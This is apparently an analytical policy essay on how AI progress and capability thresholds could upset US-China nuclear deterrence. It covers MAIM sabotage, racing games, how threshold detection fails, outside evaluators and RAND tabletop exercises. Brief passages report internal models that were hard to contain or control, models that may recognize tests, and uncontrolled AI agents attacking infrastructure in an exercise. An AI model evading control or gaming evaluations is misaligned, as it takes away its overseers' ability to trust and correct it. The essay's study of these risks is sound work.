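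Thirty years after describing the commitment problem, Fearon doubts that AI will create one this severe between nuclear powers. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win, and a nuclear crisis to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk. A country far behind in AI could still bid. It could also counter its rival's better missile defenses by hiding weapons at sea or smuggling them into the rival's territory. He concludes that the prospect of a rival getting AGI first does not justify a preemptive attack or an all-out race.

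If Fearon is right, the shift in bargaining power would be much smaller than in the example. But his argument assumes that the weaker country stays confident in its ability to retaliate, or has time to restore that ability. He accepts that efforts to restore it could themselves be dangerous. For example, a government that discovered a smuggled nuclear device in one of its ports would probably see it as a threat.

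### A deal that nobody finds

A coming shift in power can lead to war either because no peaceful arrangement would survive it or because governments fail to find a workable one in time. Better communication can prevent the second kind of war, but it can't make a country keep a promise that it will gain from breaking.

Governments may fail to reach a deal because they disagree about who would win a war. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that their army could beat Japan's. Japan's chief of staff put the odds at about even if Japan attacked at once. Japan had good intelligence on Russian weaknesses, but explaining its plan to Russia would have ruined the plan. Russia kept refusing to compromise because it believed Japan would not dare to attack.

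AI could create many secrets of this kind, since a rival cannot see from outside which algorithms a data center is running. A government that had found a way into its opponent's command network could not prove it without giving the opponent a chance to fix the flaw. In a fast takeoff, leaders might also have only weeks to understand a new capability before deciding what to concede.

In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about whether faster progress would reduce the risk of war. Kreps thinks the greatest danger lies in a long, ambiguous period before AGI, when states can easily misjudge each other, so a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Brundage argues that racing leads companies and countries to cut corners, and that a state might feel it had to strike first if it thought a rival was about to neutralize its deterrent. Kreps's argument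 applies to wars that start from misunderstanding. But if the danger comes from a real shift in power, a faster race leaves less time for compensation, and transparency only makes the shift easier to see.

### When would the country behind gain by attacking?

In a simple scenario from Pruet and colleagues, one country leads in AI and can either race ahead or agree to keep rough parity. The other country is permanently behind and can either attack the leader's AI program or wait. If the benefits of AI arrive gradually, the lagging country is worse off attacking, because it could live with the results of waiting. If AI quickly gives the leader a decisive advantage, waiting could harm the lagging country more than attacking would, so attacking becomes more attractive.

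"Spiky" AI, which excels in only a few areas, might provoke an attack, depending on which areas those are. A leap in drug design would give a nuclear rival little reason to attack. A leap in finding software flaws might look as threatening as superintelligence to a government with an old command network. But a government that recognizes a narrow threat early enough can often fix the specific weakness. In this case, it could repair or isolate the network, which would be much safer than attacking another country's data centers.

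The assumption that the weaker country will always be behind matters too. A government that expects to copy the leader's methods within months has much less to fear from waiting. Secrecy and export controls can protect a lead, but they may also convince a rival that it will never catch up.

The risk of a preventive attack may therefore be highest at a moderate takeoff speed. Oscar Delaney observes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that a very fast takeoff could take a rival by surprise, while a very slow one might never give anyone a decisive lead. A takeoff lasting months to years would probably give a rival time to notice the danger and act, but perhaps not enough time to remove it peacefully.

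### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Some analysts think the threat of such attacks could keep the peace. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this form of deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by analogy with mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, a country that seeks AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage its project before it succeeds.

The argument begins with how a rival would see a project to build superintelligence. The country running the project could lose control of its AI, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and may be able to dominate everyone else. The rival's survival is at risk either way, so it has reason to stop the project even without knowing which outcome is more likely.

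Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of increasingly severe actions:

1. Spies penetrate the project's messages, devices and buildings.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly damage training data, chips or the model itself, so that training gives disappointing results.
3. Cyberattacks openly disable data centers or the power plants that supply them.
4. Missiles or other weapons destroy those facilities.
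5. The attacker threatens targets unrelated to AI or starts a wider conflict.

"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that sabotaging an AI project is much easier than defending one. Nobody can reliably protect an above-ground data center from hypersonic missiles. An underground one could take three to five times as long to build and bring the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars, and it would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal employees. The paper therefore describes mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) as the default situation between AI powers, whether or not anyone signs a treaty.

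Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect deterrence by sabotage to stay stable without effort. They want governments to make clear which actions they would take and when, to prepare cyberattacks so that they need not use missiles, and to build large data centers far from cities. Rivals could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, which would help them distinguish a bid for superintelligence from an ordinary commercial service. AI systems might eventually carry out some inspections and report only whether a project complied. Hendrycks and colleagues also favor agreements not to fortify data centers, similar to the limits the 1972 ABM Treaty placed on missile defenses.

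Nuclear retaliation follows an attack that is usually obvious, but under MAIM a country would have to sabotage a rival's AI project before it succeeded, when the project's purpose and prospects were still uncertain. In effect, MAIM is meant to prevent a dangerous shift in power by making the threat of a limited preventive attack credible.

### Would the threat of sabotage keep the peace?

No clear event marks the point at which an AI project becomes intolerable to rivals. A country could keep adding chips and automating its research without ever taking a step large enough to justify an attack. Delaney collects arguments on both sides, drawing on a reply by Hendrycks and Adam Khoja to critics of MAIM. One answer is that vague limits can deter. Russia does not know exactly what one of its aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but the uncertainty still discourages it.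 A country could also show its limits by starting with minor sabotage and escalating if its rival continued.

This answer works better when AI advances slowly. Suppose each step up the ladder took a month, including time for the rival to work out what had happened and decide how to respond. The saboteur would need five months to climb the five steps to the top. If the rival's research was making three years of progress per year, it would advance another 15 months in that time.

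The saboteur would also need good intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues think one undisclosed flaw in an iPhone or the messaging program Slack would be enough to spy on most AI companies. That may be true, but researchers' messages would not show what a model will be able to do in six months, which the researchers may not know themselves. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in the volume by Kreps and colleagues that civilian and military AI look nearly identical. Inspections close enough to tell them apart, they argue, would expose commercial and military secrets. AI inspectors that reported only their verdict might solve this problem, but even Hendrycks and colleagues call them speculative.

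Sabotage is also harder when the targets are dispersed. Suppose a country planned to train a model for six months in ten equal data centers, and saboteurs disabled four of them at the start. If the rest could share the work perfectly, training would take ten months, a delay of only four. The saboteurs would have to disable half the centers to cause a six-month delay. In practice the delay might be longer, because training needs fast connections between chips. Delaney also notes that AI computing is still highly concentrated, and that hardening it would take a long time.

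He adds that a few nuclear weapons exploded high above the United States could damage electronics across the continent and set AI back by years. This is a reply to the claim that sabotage would fail, but a poor defense of MAIM as a way to avoid nuclear war.

Sabotage could also create constant suspicion. Training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons, which Hendrycks and colleagues see as useful cover for a secret attack. For the same reason, a company could mistake a software fault for sabotage. A government might feel pressure to attack before its rival finished an underground data center or dispersed its chips, and that would give the rival a reason to build in secret.

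Threatening to retaliate in kind might not prevent the first attack. Karl Mueller, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, points out that a country losing the AI race might accept damage to its own program in exchange for damage to the leading country's more valuable program. To deter it, the leading country would have to threaten something worse, which brings back the danger of escalation that limited sabotage was supposed to avoid.

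A nuclear power might also think its rival was bluffing. Governments have carried out sabotage, as the Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear program showed, but Iran could not answer with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. It did not, even though China had no nuclear weapons until 1964 and many American officials expected a nuclear-armed China to be more dangerous.

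The temptation MAIM describes is real, and secret cyberattacks on AI projects seem quite likely. But there is much less reason to expect these attacks to lead to stable deterrence. Nuclear deterrence took years to develop, and each side could usually tell whether the other had used a nuclear weapon. Mazarr proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favors resilience.

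### How likely is it that sabotage would work?

Delaney breaks the argument into three premises, using the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur:

| Premise | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | about 70% |
| If so, China attacks American AI development and delays it by at least six months | about 60% |
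| If so, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war | about 60% |

Multiplying the three estimates gives about 25 percent. Delaney justifies this by treating the premises as largely independent, but the calculation doesn't require independence, because each estimate after the first is conditional on the earlier premises being true. If the three figures were unconditional, the chance that all the premises were true could be anywhere from zero to 60 percent.

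Making the last estimate truly conditional is harder. Delaney notes that China is less likely to attack if it expects a strong American response. An attack would therefore be some evidence that the United States was likely to back down. Suppose American leaders are equally likely to be cautious or bold. If they are cautious, China attacks 90 percent of the time and they back down 90 percent of the time. If they are bold, both figures are 30 percent. On average, the chance that China attacks is 60 percent, and so is the chance that American leaders would back down. But if China does attack, the chance that they back down is 75 percent. Delaney's total would then rise from 25 to about 32 percent. The effect would be smaller if China knew little about American intentions.

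Delaney also misdescribes his 25 percent total as the chance that MAIM slows AI development by at least six months. His second premise already includes that delay, so his estimates put the chance of a delay at 42 percent. The 25 percent is the chance of a delay followed by an American retreat. The remaining 17 percentage points cover cases in which China does serious damage and the United States refuses to back down. Not all of these would end in war, but they are the most dangerous outcomes in the calculation, and Delaney's total leaves them out.

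The estimates also leave out successful deterrence. If the United States decided not to race because it feared sabotage, China would never have to attack, so the second premise would be false even though MAIM had worked. The total is also sensitive to small changes, falling to 15 percent if each estimate is ten points lower and rising to 39 percent if each is ten points higher. Delaney's list of premises is more useful than the total because it shows that MAIM depends on all three of Chinese fears, Chinese actions and American restraint.

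### Games of racing and sabotage

RAND researchers have used game theory to study when countries would race in the first place. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, give two identical countries a choice between developing AGI at a normal pace and accelerating at the expense of safety. Getting AGI first is worth A and getting it second is worth B. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance of being first falls to x. If either accelerates, both suffer an expected cost c from accidents, misuse or conflict. Accelerating is the better choice, whatever the other country does, if

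(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 20 percent, the left side is 24. The table shows what happens when the shared cost is below or above 24.

| | Shared cost of 10 | Shared cost of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither accelerates | 60 each | 60 each |
| One accelerates: its payoff | 74 | 54 |
| One accelerates: the other's payoff | 26 | 6 |
| Both accelerate | 50 each | 30 each |

With a cost of 10, each country does better by accelerating, so both do, and each ends up with 50 instead of 60. This is a prisoner's dilemma. With a cost of 30, a country no longer gains by accelerating alone, and both can safely hold back if they trust each other. But each would hold back only if it thought the other was at least 80 percent likely to do the same.

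Abraham and colleagues then let the countries invest repeatedly, with some chance that AGI arrives in each round. Restraint becomes harder to sustain as AGI seems closer. With the lower shared cost, accelerating alone adds 14 to a country's payoff when AGI arrives. Suppose each country commits to one pace until then. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving each year, mutual restraint can hold only if it earns each country at least 1.6 more per year than accelerating alone would. If the chance is 50 percent, it must earn each at least 14 more per year.

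If two countries can respond to each other's choices, the threat of a permanent race can keep both from accelerating while AGI seems distant, provided that mutual restraint is better for both each year than mutual racing. But the threat works only if each can detect the other's cheating. The model also assumes that exactly one country will develop AGI first and that the two have the same payoffs and information, which is not true of the United States and China.

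Neither country can attack the other in this model, but Root (2026) adds that option in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. Cooperation between the United States and China would produce the most economic growth, but in the basic version of Root's game both choose sabotage. Powerful new weapons, repeated play and the possibility of a preemptive strike each make competition worse. Cooperation becomes possible when Root adds risks that threaten both countries, such as misuse or loss of control, and lets those risks accumulate.

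Root's basic result weakens the case for MAIM. A threat of sabotage deters a country from racing only if the country believes it can avoid sabotage by holding back. If its rival's best choice is sabotage either way, holding back doesn't protect it. Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that governments make such choices repeatedly and can negotiate, but repetition makes matters worse in Root's model. Whether repetition helps seems to depend on what countries can do to each other between rounds and how well they can observe it.

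Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question whether a rival is bound to race. They argue that one country's choice affects the other's, and that supporters of racing underestimate its risks, including preventive war. Their point is strongest when the shared cost is high. In the example with a cost of 30, a government that announced it was racing could reduce its rival's trust below 80 percent and start a race that neither country wanted.

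None of these models can show how likely war is, because that depends on payoffs nobody can measure. They do show that each country's choice depends on what its leaders believe A, B, x and c to be, whether or not those beliefs are correct.

### What do American and Chinese leaders believe?

Mueller argues that stability depends more on what leaders expect AI to do than on what it can do. In the earlier sabotage example, a government certain that power would shift would accept up to a 7 percent risk of nuclear war to stop it, while one that gave the shift a 10 percent chance would accept only 0.7 percent. A change in a leader's expectations alone could therefore increase the danger tenfold.

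American leaders often talk about winning an AI race. In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that the government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had "Winning the Race" in its title and called victory imperative. But a politician who talks about a race may mean sales, jobs or technical standards. Such statements are good evidence that American leaders want to be ahead, but much weaker evidence that they expect AI to make nuclear deterrence obsolete.

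Private views seem less settled. Pruet and colleagues interviewed senior national security figures, none of whom was confident they could predict AI's effects. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, said decision-makers were hearing both that AI "will end the human race" and that it "can't add 4 digit numbers". Several interviewees said civilian and military leaders had an uneven understanding of the technology. Officials this uncertain are unlikely to start a war over a predicted threshold, but one dramatic demonstration might quickly change their minds.

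The evidence on Chinese leaders is thinner. Delaney says influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that large language models will lead to superintelligence. Mueller thinks Beijing may be content to let American companies reach AGI first, then copy their work and use it more effectively. Chinese leaders may also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company. Any of these beliefs would make a preventive attack less attractive.

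These are outside assessments, and at least Mueller's predates the rapid progress of 2026. In August 2026, the Center for a New American Security's *Superpowers and AGI* said that AGI's effect on competition between the two countries had still received comparatively little rigorous attention. Public statements by either government would not settle the matter, because leaders have reasons to hide their fears and their plans.

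Much of what foreign governments hear about American AI comes from companies that need to attract investors. Mueller warns against overselling AGI's military potential to an insecure rival, but admits that the US government has much less influence over the discussion than those companies do. Chinese leaders may see a threat in a promise of overwhelming superiority that an American company meant as marketing.

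Chinese skepticism could also become dangerous if it lasted too long. If China's government became convinced that the United States would gain a decisive lead only a few months before it happened, it would have few options besides sabotage, nuclear threats and accepting whatever came next.

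## How would governments know that a threshold was near?

For a government to respond safely to a threat, its officials would have to notice what a rival's AI could do, work out what that meant for nuclear forces and persuade their leaders in time. If each step had a 70 percent chance of succeeding once the previous one had, all three would succeed only 34 percent of the time. Perfect intelligence about the AI would raise that to just 49 percent. Delays also add up. If noticing took six months and the other two steps took nine months each, a threat that needed three years to mature would be only a year away when the response began.

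### What companies test for

AI companies learn what a new model can do before anyone else, so their tests are an obvious source of early warning. The tests check whether a model has reached a danger threshold, a level of ability that calls for stronger safeguards or closer study. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers dangers such as models acting against their developers' intentions, the automation of AI research, and help with new biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI also watches for critical cyber capabilities.

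Few of these thresholds concern nuclear deterrence, probably for practical reasons. Companies wrote them mainly to address criminals, accidents and uncontrolled models, whereas a navy that used AI to track submarines would be a customer using the product as intended. A realistic test would need recordings of submarines or details of command networks, which governments guard closely. If a company ran such a test, publishing a worrying result would reveal a country's weakness.

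Existing thresholds for cyberattack capability and automated AI research still give indirect warning, because a model that is very good at cyberattacks could threaten NC3, and one that automates AI research could speed up progress in many other areas. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic's threshold for automated research has two conditions. The company must see or expect progress in capabilities at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to it, and automation must be a plausible cause.

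Cotra, who works at METR, thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), in which she took no part, found that progress had roughly doubled in pace since October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range of uncertainty as about 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic had told prospective investors only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

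So even with unusually good access, informed people disagreed about whether the company had crossed a numerical threshold. A speed threshold also gives late warning, because nobody can measure a sustained pace until it has lasted a while. The public learned of METR's finding about a year after the acceleration began.

The doubling may also understate how much the work inside the company has changed. Cotra reasons that extra computing power provides part of the growth in capability, so to double the total, researchers would have to improve algorithms two to three times as fast. If their labor and the computing power for experiments matter equally, the pace of improvement rises with the square root of labor, so labor must speed up four to nine times. Because ideas get harder to find, she puts the current figure at perhaps ten times. These estimates depend heavily on her assumptions. If labor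 counted for 70 percent instead of half, a speedup of about three to five times would have been enough at the start. Either way, an outsider who saw only the overall pace would underestimate how far automation had gone.

Many tests are also no longer informative. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covered Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, noted that models had already reached the top of most of the company's tests of autonomous work. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff to conclude that its model could not easily replace entry-level researchers. Those staff may well have known more than any test could reveal, but a foreign government cannot check their judgment. Anthropic also acknowledges that models may recognize tests more often than it believes and that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale".

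Even a perfect test measures only a model that already exists. Pruet and colleagues argue that useful warning requires some ability to look ahead. A government that needs ten years to replace a submarine fleet can't wait until a company has built the model that threatens the fleet.

### What outsiders can see

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company cannot veto what they publish but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors, so outside experts study it and publish their conclusions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce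 and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

These terms are better than earlier ones. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published account. Anthropic had the right to veto *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), though it made no redactions. The reviewers, who were METR researchers, worked only from the company's internal risk report. They were not confident that their methods would detect a higher risk, but their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was indeed low, mainly because the models were not capable enough. That reassurance may not last long when capabilities are growing quickly.

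Giving evaluators better access does not necessarily give the public better evidence. Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative about the acceleration of Anthropic's research, to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That aim is reasonable, but a rival government would want to see the removed evidence. Without it, Chinese officials would have to trust an American nonprofit's account of an American company.

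Assessors also do a different job from nuclear analysts. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as a way to confirm or add evidence to claims about safety-critical capabilities and safeguards. An assessor could do that well without considering how a model might affect a foreign country's submarines.

Foreign governments may have no access to the strongest models. On November 24, 2026, Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed their companies could release them safely. Some wanted training to stop, and staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

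If a rival can test only public models, its knowledge of American AI is out of date by however long companies hold new models back. A six-month delay would hide half a year of progress at the pace before AI sped up research, a year of progress at twice that pace, and five years of progress in an intelligence explosion that fit ten years into one. Withholding a dangerous model may be the right choice for safety, but it also makes foreign governments more likely to underestimate or overestimate American capabilities.

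The secrecy is far from complete. Axios learned about the internal models from people who worked with them, companies sometimes publish their discoveries, and foreign governments have spies. But a published discovery shows one thing a model can do and doesn't reveal the limits of its other abilities.

The developer's own government may not know much more. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) found that governments in a simulated crisis depended on whatever information the developer chose to share.

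### What would a new capability mean for nuclear forces?

Governments can learn little about an AI system's effect on nuclear forces from high test scores. Experts at a discussion described by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) thought definitions of AI based on benchmarks were poorly suited to judging strategic risk. They preferred to ask whether a system could automate much of research and development, work alone for long periods or affect military outcomes.

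Judging what a technical advance means militarily takes specialist knowledge. For example, an engineer might find that a new program can recognize a sound a quarter as strong as before. If sound spreads evenly in all directions, its strength falls with the square of the distance, so the program doubles the range at which a sensor can hear a submarine. Each sensor then covers four times the area, and a navy needs about a quarter as many. The engineer might not realize this and record only a modest software improvement. A naval officer would see the military significance immediately, but might never hear about the program.

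More than 60 people from government, industry, research and philanthropy discussed this problem in Washington in February 2026. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), participants repeatedly said that policymakers often do not understand current models well enough to write precise rules, while AI developers often do not understand nuclear operations or crisis decisions. Several called this a translation problem, and secrecy makes it worse because the few people who know a submarine's noise level usually can't discuss it with an AI company.

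A navy could get more direct evidence by using AI to look for its own submarines. It knows where they are, so it can check every answer, which a rival cannot easily do. Finding a submarine would give the navy a strong reason to change how the fleet operates. Failing to find one would be only mildly reassuring, because a rival might have better sensors, and a country that is behind in AI could test its submarines only against its own weaker models.

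Pruet and colleagues propose two measures of how much AI a country could use. The first, National Inference Compute, is the rate at which a country can keep producing AI output of a given quality. (Inference means running a trained model.) For example, country A might have one million chips that each produce 500 tokens, or fragments of words, per second from a sufficiently good model. Country B might have two million older chips that each produce 100. A could produce 500 million tokens per second and B 200 million, even though B has twice as many chips.

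This measure is more informative than counting chips but harder to observe, because better software could double B's total without any visible construction. The total also depends on how good a model the task requires. If only A had a model good enough to design sensors, B's capacity for that work would be zero.

Compute Mobilization Latency is the time between a government's decision to use computing power for a national purpose and that power becoming available. Suppose A's chips belong to forty companies, and its government needs 90 days to bring 60 percent of its capacity under national direction. B's government can redirect 80 percent of its capacity in three days. B would have 160 million tokens per second from the third day, while A would have nothing until the ninetieth and 300 million after that. A's larger capacity would be useless in a month-long crisis, and A would not catch up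 in total work done until about day 189.

Mobilization time depends on contracts, security clearances and the movement of secret data, which satellites cannot photograph. A government could measure its own mobilization time by holding a rehearsal, but its rivals might mistake the rehearsal for preparation for war. Both measures also show only the available effort, not what it achieves. Pruet and colleagues do not say what level of either measure should cause alarm.

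Nuclear inspectors have an easier task because they know from physics roughly how much enriched uranium or plutonium is significant. In an essay for the Federation of American Scientists, Ankit Panda points out that nobody can set a similar threshold for computing power, because data, training methods and system design also matter a great deal.

Military equipment gives clearer signs, but always leaves something important uncertain:

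| Visible sign | What an observer can learn | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| New data centers | Roughly how much computing power a rival has | What the chips are working on |
| Radar satellites | How often they pass over missile trucks | How reliably software can recognize a truck |
| Undersea sensors and drones | Where a rival is searching | How far away they can detect a submarine |
| New missile interceptors | How many missiles a rival might be able to engage | Whether the interceptors can ignore decoys |

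The uncertain part usually depends on software, which AI could improve fastest. A network of ocean sensors might therefore pose little danger for years, then become dangerous after an update that outsiders could not see.

A rival's behavior may provide another clue. If its attack submarines come near a country's missile submarines by chance an average of once a year, there is only about a 0.4 percent chance of five or more such encounters in one year. But a careful rival would keep its submarines farther away or track the missile submarines with sensors that work from a distance.

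### Would leaders believe a warning?

Governments may doubt a rival's breakthrough even when they have physical evidence of it. After the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, American aircraft collected radioactive particles from the atmosphere. Panda writes that analysts still disagreed about whether the particles came from a weapon or an accident, and that Truman seemed to doubt well after 1949 that the Soviets had the bomb. An AI breakthrough would leave no radioactive particles, so it would be easier to doubt.

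RAND has used its "Day After AGI" exercises to study how officials might react. Girven reported in October 2025 that RAND had held 52 sessions over the previous year, using nine scenarios. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the format. In each session, 10 to 16 people spend two hours on a two-stage crisis. They usually play senior members of the US National Security Council, and a facilitator playing the national security adviser asks what they would recommend to the president.

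*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of the scenario closest to a strategic threshold. Players first learned from American intelligence that China's leadership had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announced that it had crossed what it considered the threshold for AGI, and asked for government support. Players wanted to know whether these technical claims were true and whether being first would bring a lasting advantage.

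The players' advice depended on how much time they thought the government had, which depended on how they defined AGI. Those who expected the first country to reach AGI to gain a major advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even though it would mean bypassing normal government procedures. Players who worried most about falling behind China tended to favor speeding up American work or hindering China's, while those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. Officials who read the same intelligence report could therefore recommend opposite policies.

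In the four runs of the robot insurgency scenario, players faced a huge cyberattack of unknown origin. They didn't learn until the second stage, about a week later in the game, that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. Before that, they favored incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, an AI system or someone else. They wanted the government to be able to analyze AI quickly, but many noted that most people with the necessary skills worked for private companies.

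*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten sessions of a simulation about an AI-designed virus, with 119 officials, analysts and other experts as players. They gave the highest priority to better biological surveillance and early warning. That is encouraging, but having just spent two hours in a simulated pandemic probably made them more likely to favor early warning.

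These exercises are better at revealing disagreements than at predicting decisions. Real officials would have staff, secret intelligence and much more to lose. RAND also did not randomly tell some players that they had a year and others a month, so the link between time and advice may partly reflect players' existing views. Even so, if officials' definitions of AGI determine how urgent they think a crisis is, they should find out how those definitions differ before a crisis begins.

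Leaders also have good reason to distrust warnings about rare events. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance in any year that a rival is close to being able to disarm a country. The country's analysts would raise the alarm in 90 percent of such years, but also in 10 percent of all other years. After an alarm, the chance that the danger was real would be only about 16 percent. A second alarm from an independent group with the same record would raise it to 62 percent. But two groups relying on the same leaked document are not independent, and in a fast takeoff there may be no time for a second opinion.

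A 16 percent chance is enough to justify sending an extra submarine to sea, but far too low to justify an attack. Even cautious responses are risky, because a rival may see them as preparation for a first strike. Acting on a false alarm can create a real danger, as the American response to the supposed missile gap did. Leaders who have heard several false alarms may also ignore a genuine warning.

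Pruet and colleagues warn that better information can be dangerous too. It might convince a government that it could win a war, or expose a weakness in its opponent's defenses. A country that used AI to search for its own submarines and found them easily would learn that they were vulnerable, and would also learn something about how to find its rival's.

They also see a danger that uncertainty could lead governments to do nothing. If scientists can't say whether AI will soon undermine existing defenses, expensive changes look premature, and the result may be "a period of false stability". Pruet and colleagues add that much of the debate over far more capable AI is now about whether it will arrive in two years or ten. Either estimate gives a navy that needs ten years to field a response a reason to start now.

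Governments have good reason to delay a new class of submarine until the danger is clearer, since acting early may mean spending a fortune on countering the wrong threat. But that risk is a poor reason to put off tests that could show whether AI can find the submarines already at sea.

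## What could policymakers do before a threshold is reached?

Governments have to prepare without knowing whether an AI takeoff would last one year or ten, or whether it will happen at all. The best measures would help in both a slow takeoff and a fast one without alarming a rival, but few meet all three criteria. A new class of submarine could protect a navy from a threat that arrives in 2045 but not from one that arrives in 2028. Sending every missile truck out of its garrison would help within hours, but a rival might think an attack was coming.

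The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), which draws on workshops with more than 300 participants, favors policies that would work across several possible futures for AI. It also recommends asking whether the evidence that could settle a disagreement is likely to arrive in time to act on it.

### What can a country do alone?

Nikita Lalwani gave 80,000 Hours a list of "no-regrets" steps for governments to take however AI develops. One is to review nuclear systems for weaknesses that advanced AI could exploit, especially in software. A review of NC3 would help even if it missed some flaws, as long as a launch order could travel through several channels. If an attacker has a 50 percent chance of blocking each of five independent channels, the chance of blocking all five is about 3 percent. Repairs that cut the chance per channel to 20 percent would reduce the chance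 of blocking all five to about 0.03 percent. A component shared by every channel would undo most of that protection, so reviewers should look for shared components first.

The findings would also be a guide to attacking the network, so a government would need to run the AI on isolated computers and let very few people read the results. Rivals would have little reason to object to the repairs, because leaders who trust their network to deliver an order feel less pressure to launch early.

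Diversifying retaliatory forces protects a country against discoveries that nobody predicted. Suppose each type of weapon has a 10 percent chance of becoming easy to find in the next decade. A country that relies on one type, as Britain does, has a 10 percent chance of losing its deterrent. With two types and independent risks, the chance falls to 1 percent. But a new type of weapon can take a decade or more to build, so in a fast takeoff a country would have to use its existing forces differently, such as by keeping more submarines at sea. Rivals would also find some weapons more threatening than others. A well-hidden missile that takes hours to arrive is useful mainly for retaliation, while an accurate one that can reach silos in ten minutes looks like part of a first strike.

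A government can probably gain more by shortening the time it needs to field countermeasures than by detecting threats sooner. In the earlier example of a threat that matured in three years, if the defender had already designed and tested a response, it could field it in four years instead of ten, which would shrink the window of vulnerability from eight years to two. Noticing the threat immediately would shorten the window by only one year.

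Much of this preparation is routine work, such as storing netting and decoys near missile bases, keeping production lines open and signing contracts in advance. Stored decoys pose little threat to a rival, but officials have to guess which sensors will be used against them.

Policymakers could take several steps without predicting when AGI will arrive. They could start bringing AI experts into nuclear planning immediately and at little cost. Lalwani called building this kind of expertise in government the "lowest-hanging fruit". Smith and colleagues report that players in RAND's robot insurgency exercises wanted rapid analysis of AI, more resilient infrastructure, and a detailed response plan written before the crisis.

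Lalwani also advised officials to be careful with statements about racing to advanced AI or being first to build a wonder weapon. Officials give up nothing by showing this restraint, and it helps at any speed of takeoff, but it may not persuade a rival that can see what the government is doing. IFP, an American policy institute, wants the United States to extend its lead in AI, partly to gain time and leverage for managing the risks of automated AI research. Its recommendations include tighter controls on AI chips and the machines that make them. Chinese officials would probably pay more attention to those controls than to more careful American statements.

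### The cost of being harder to disarm

Some ways of protecting a nuclear force make accidents more likely. Sam Winter-Levy gave 80,000 Hours the example of missile trucks that drive faster so that an attacker can't target them. Forces that communicate less to avoid interception may be harder to recall after a mistake. A government that expects an attack on its command network may let lower-level commanders launch on their own authority.

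Suppose delegating launch authority to 20 commanders halves the yearly chance of a successful disarming attack, from 0.2 to 0.1 percent. If each commander has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of launching by mistake, delegation adds about 0.2 percentage points of risk and removes only 0.1. If an AI breakthrough had raised the chance of attack to 2 percent, halving it would remove a full percentage point, which would be worth the extra risk. Delegation could therefore make sense during a few months of a takeoff but not in the following decade, and a government that delegated authority in a panic might be slow to take it back.

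Winter-Levy also warned that even successful countermeasures can feed an arms race. Each country adds warheads, decoys and launchers because it feels insecure, and sees the other's additions as hostile. He expects the countries to remain able to retaliate but does not find the result reassuring.

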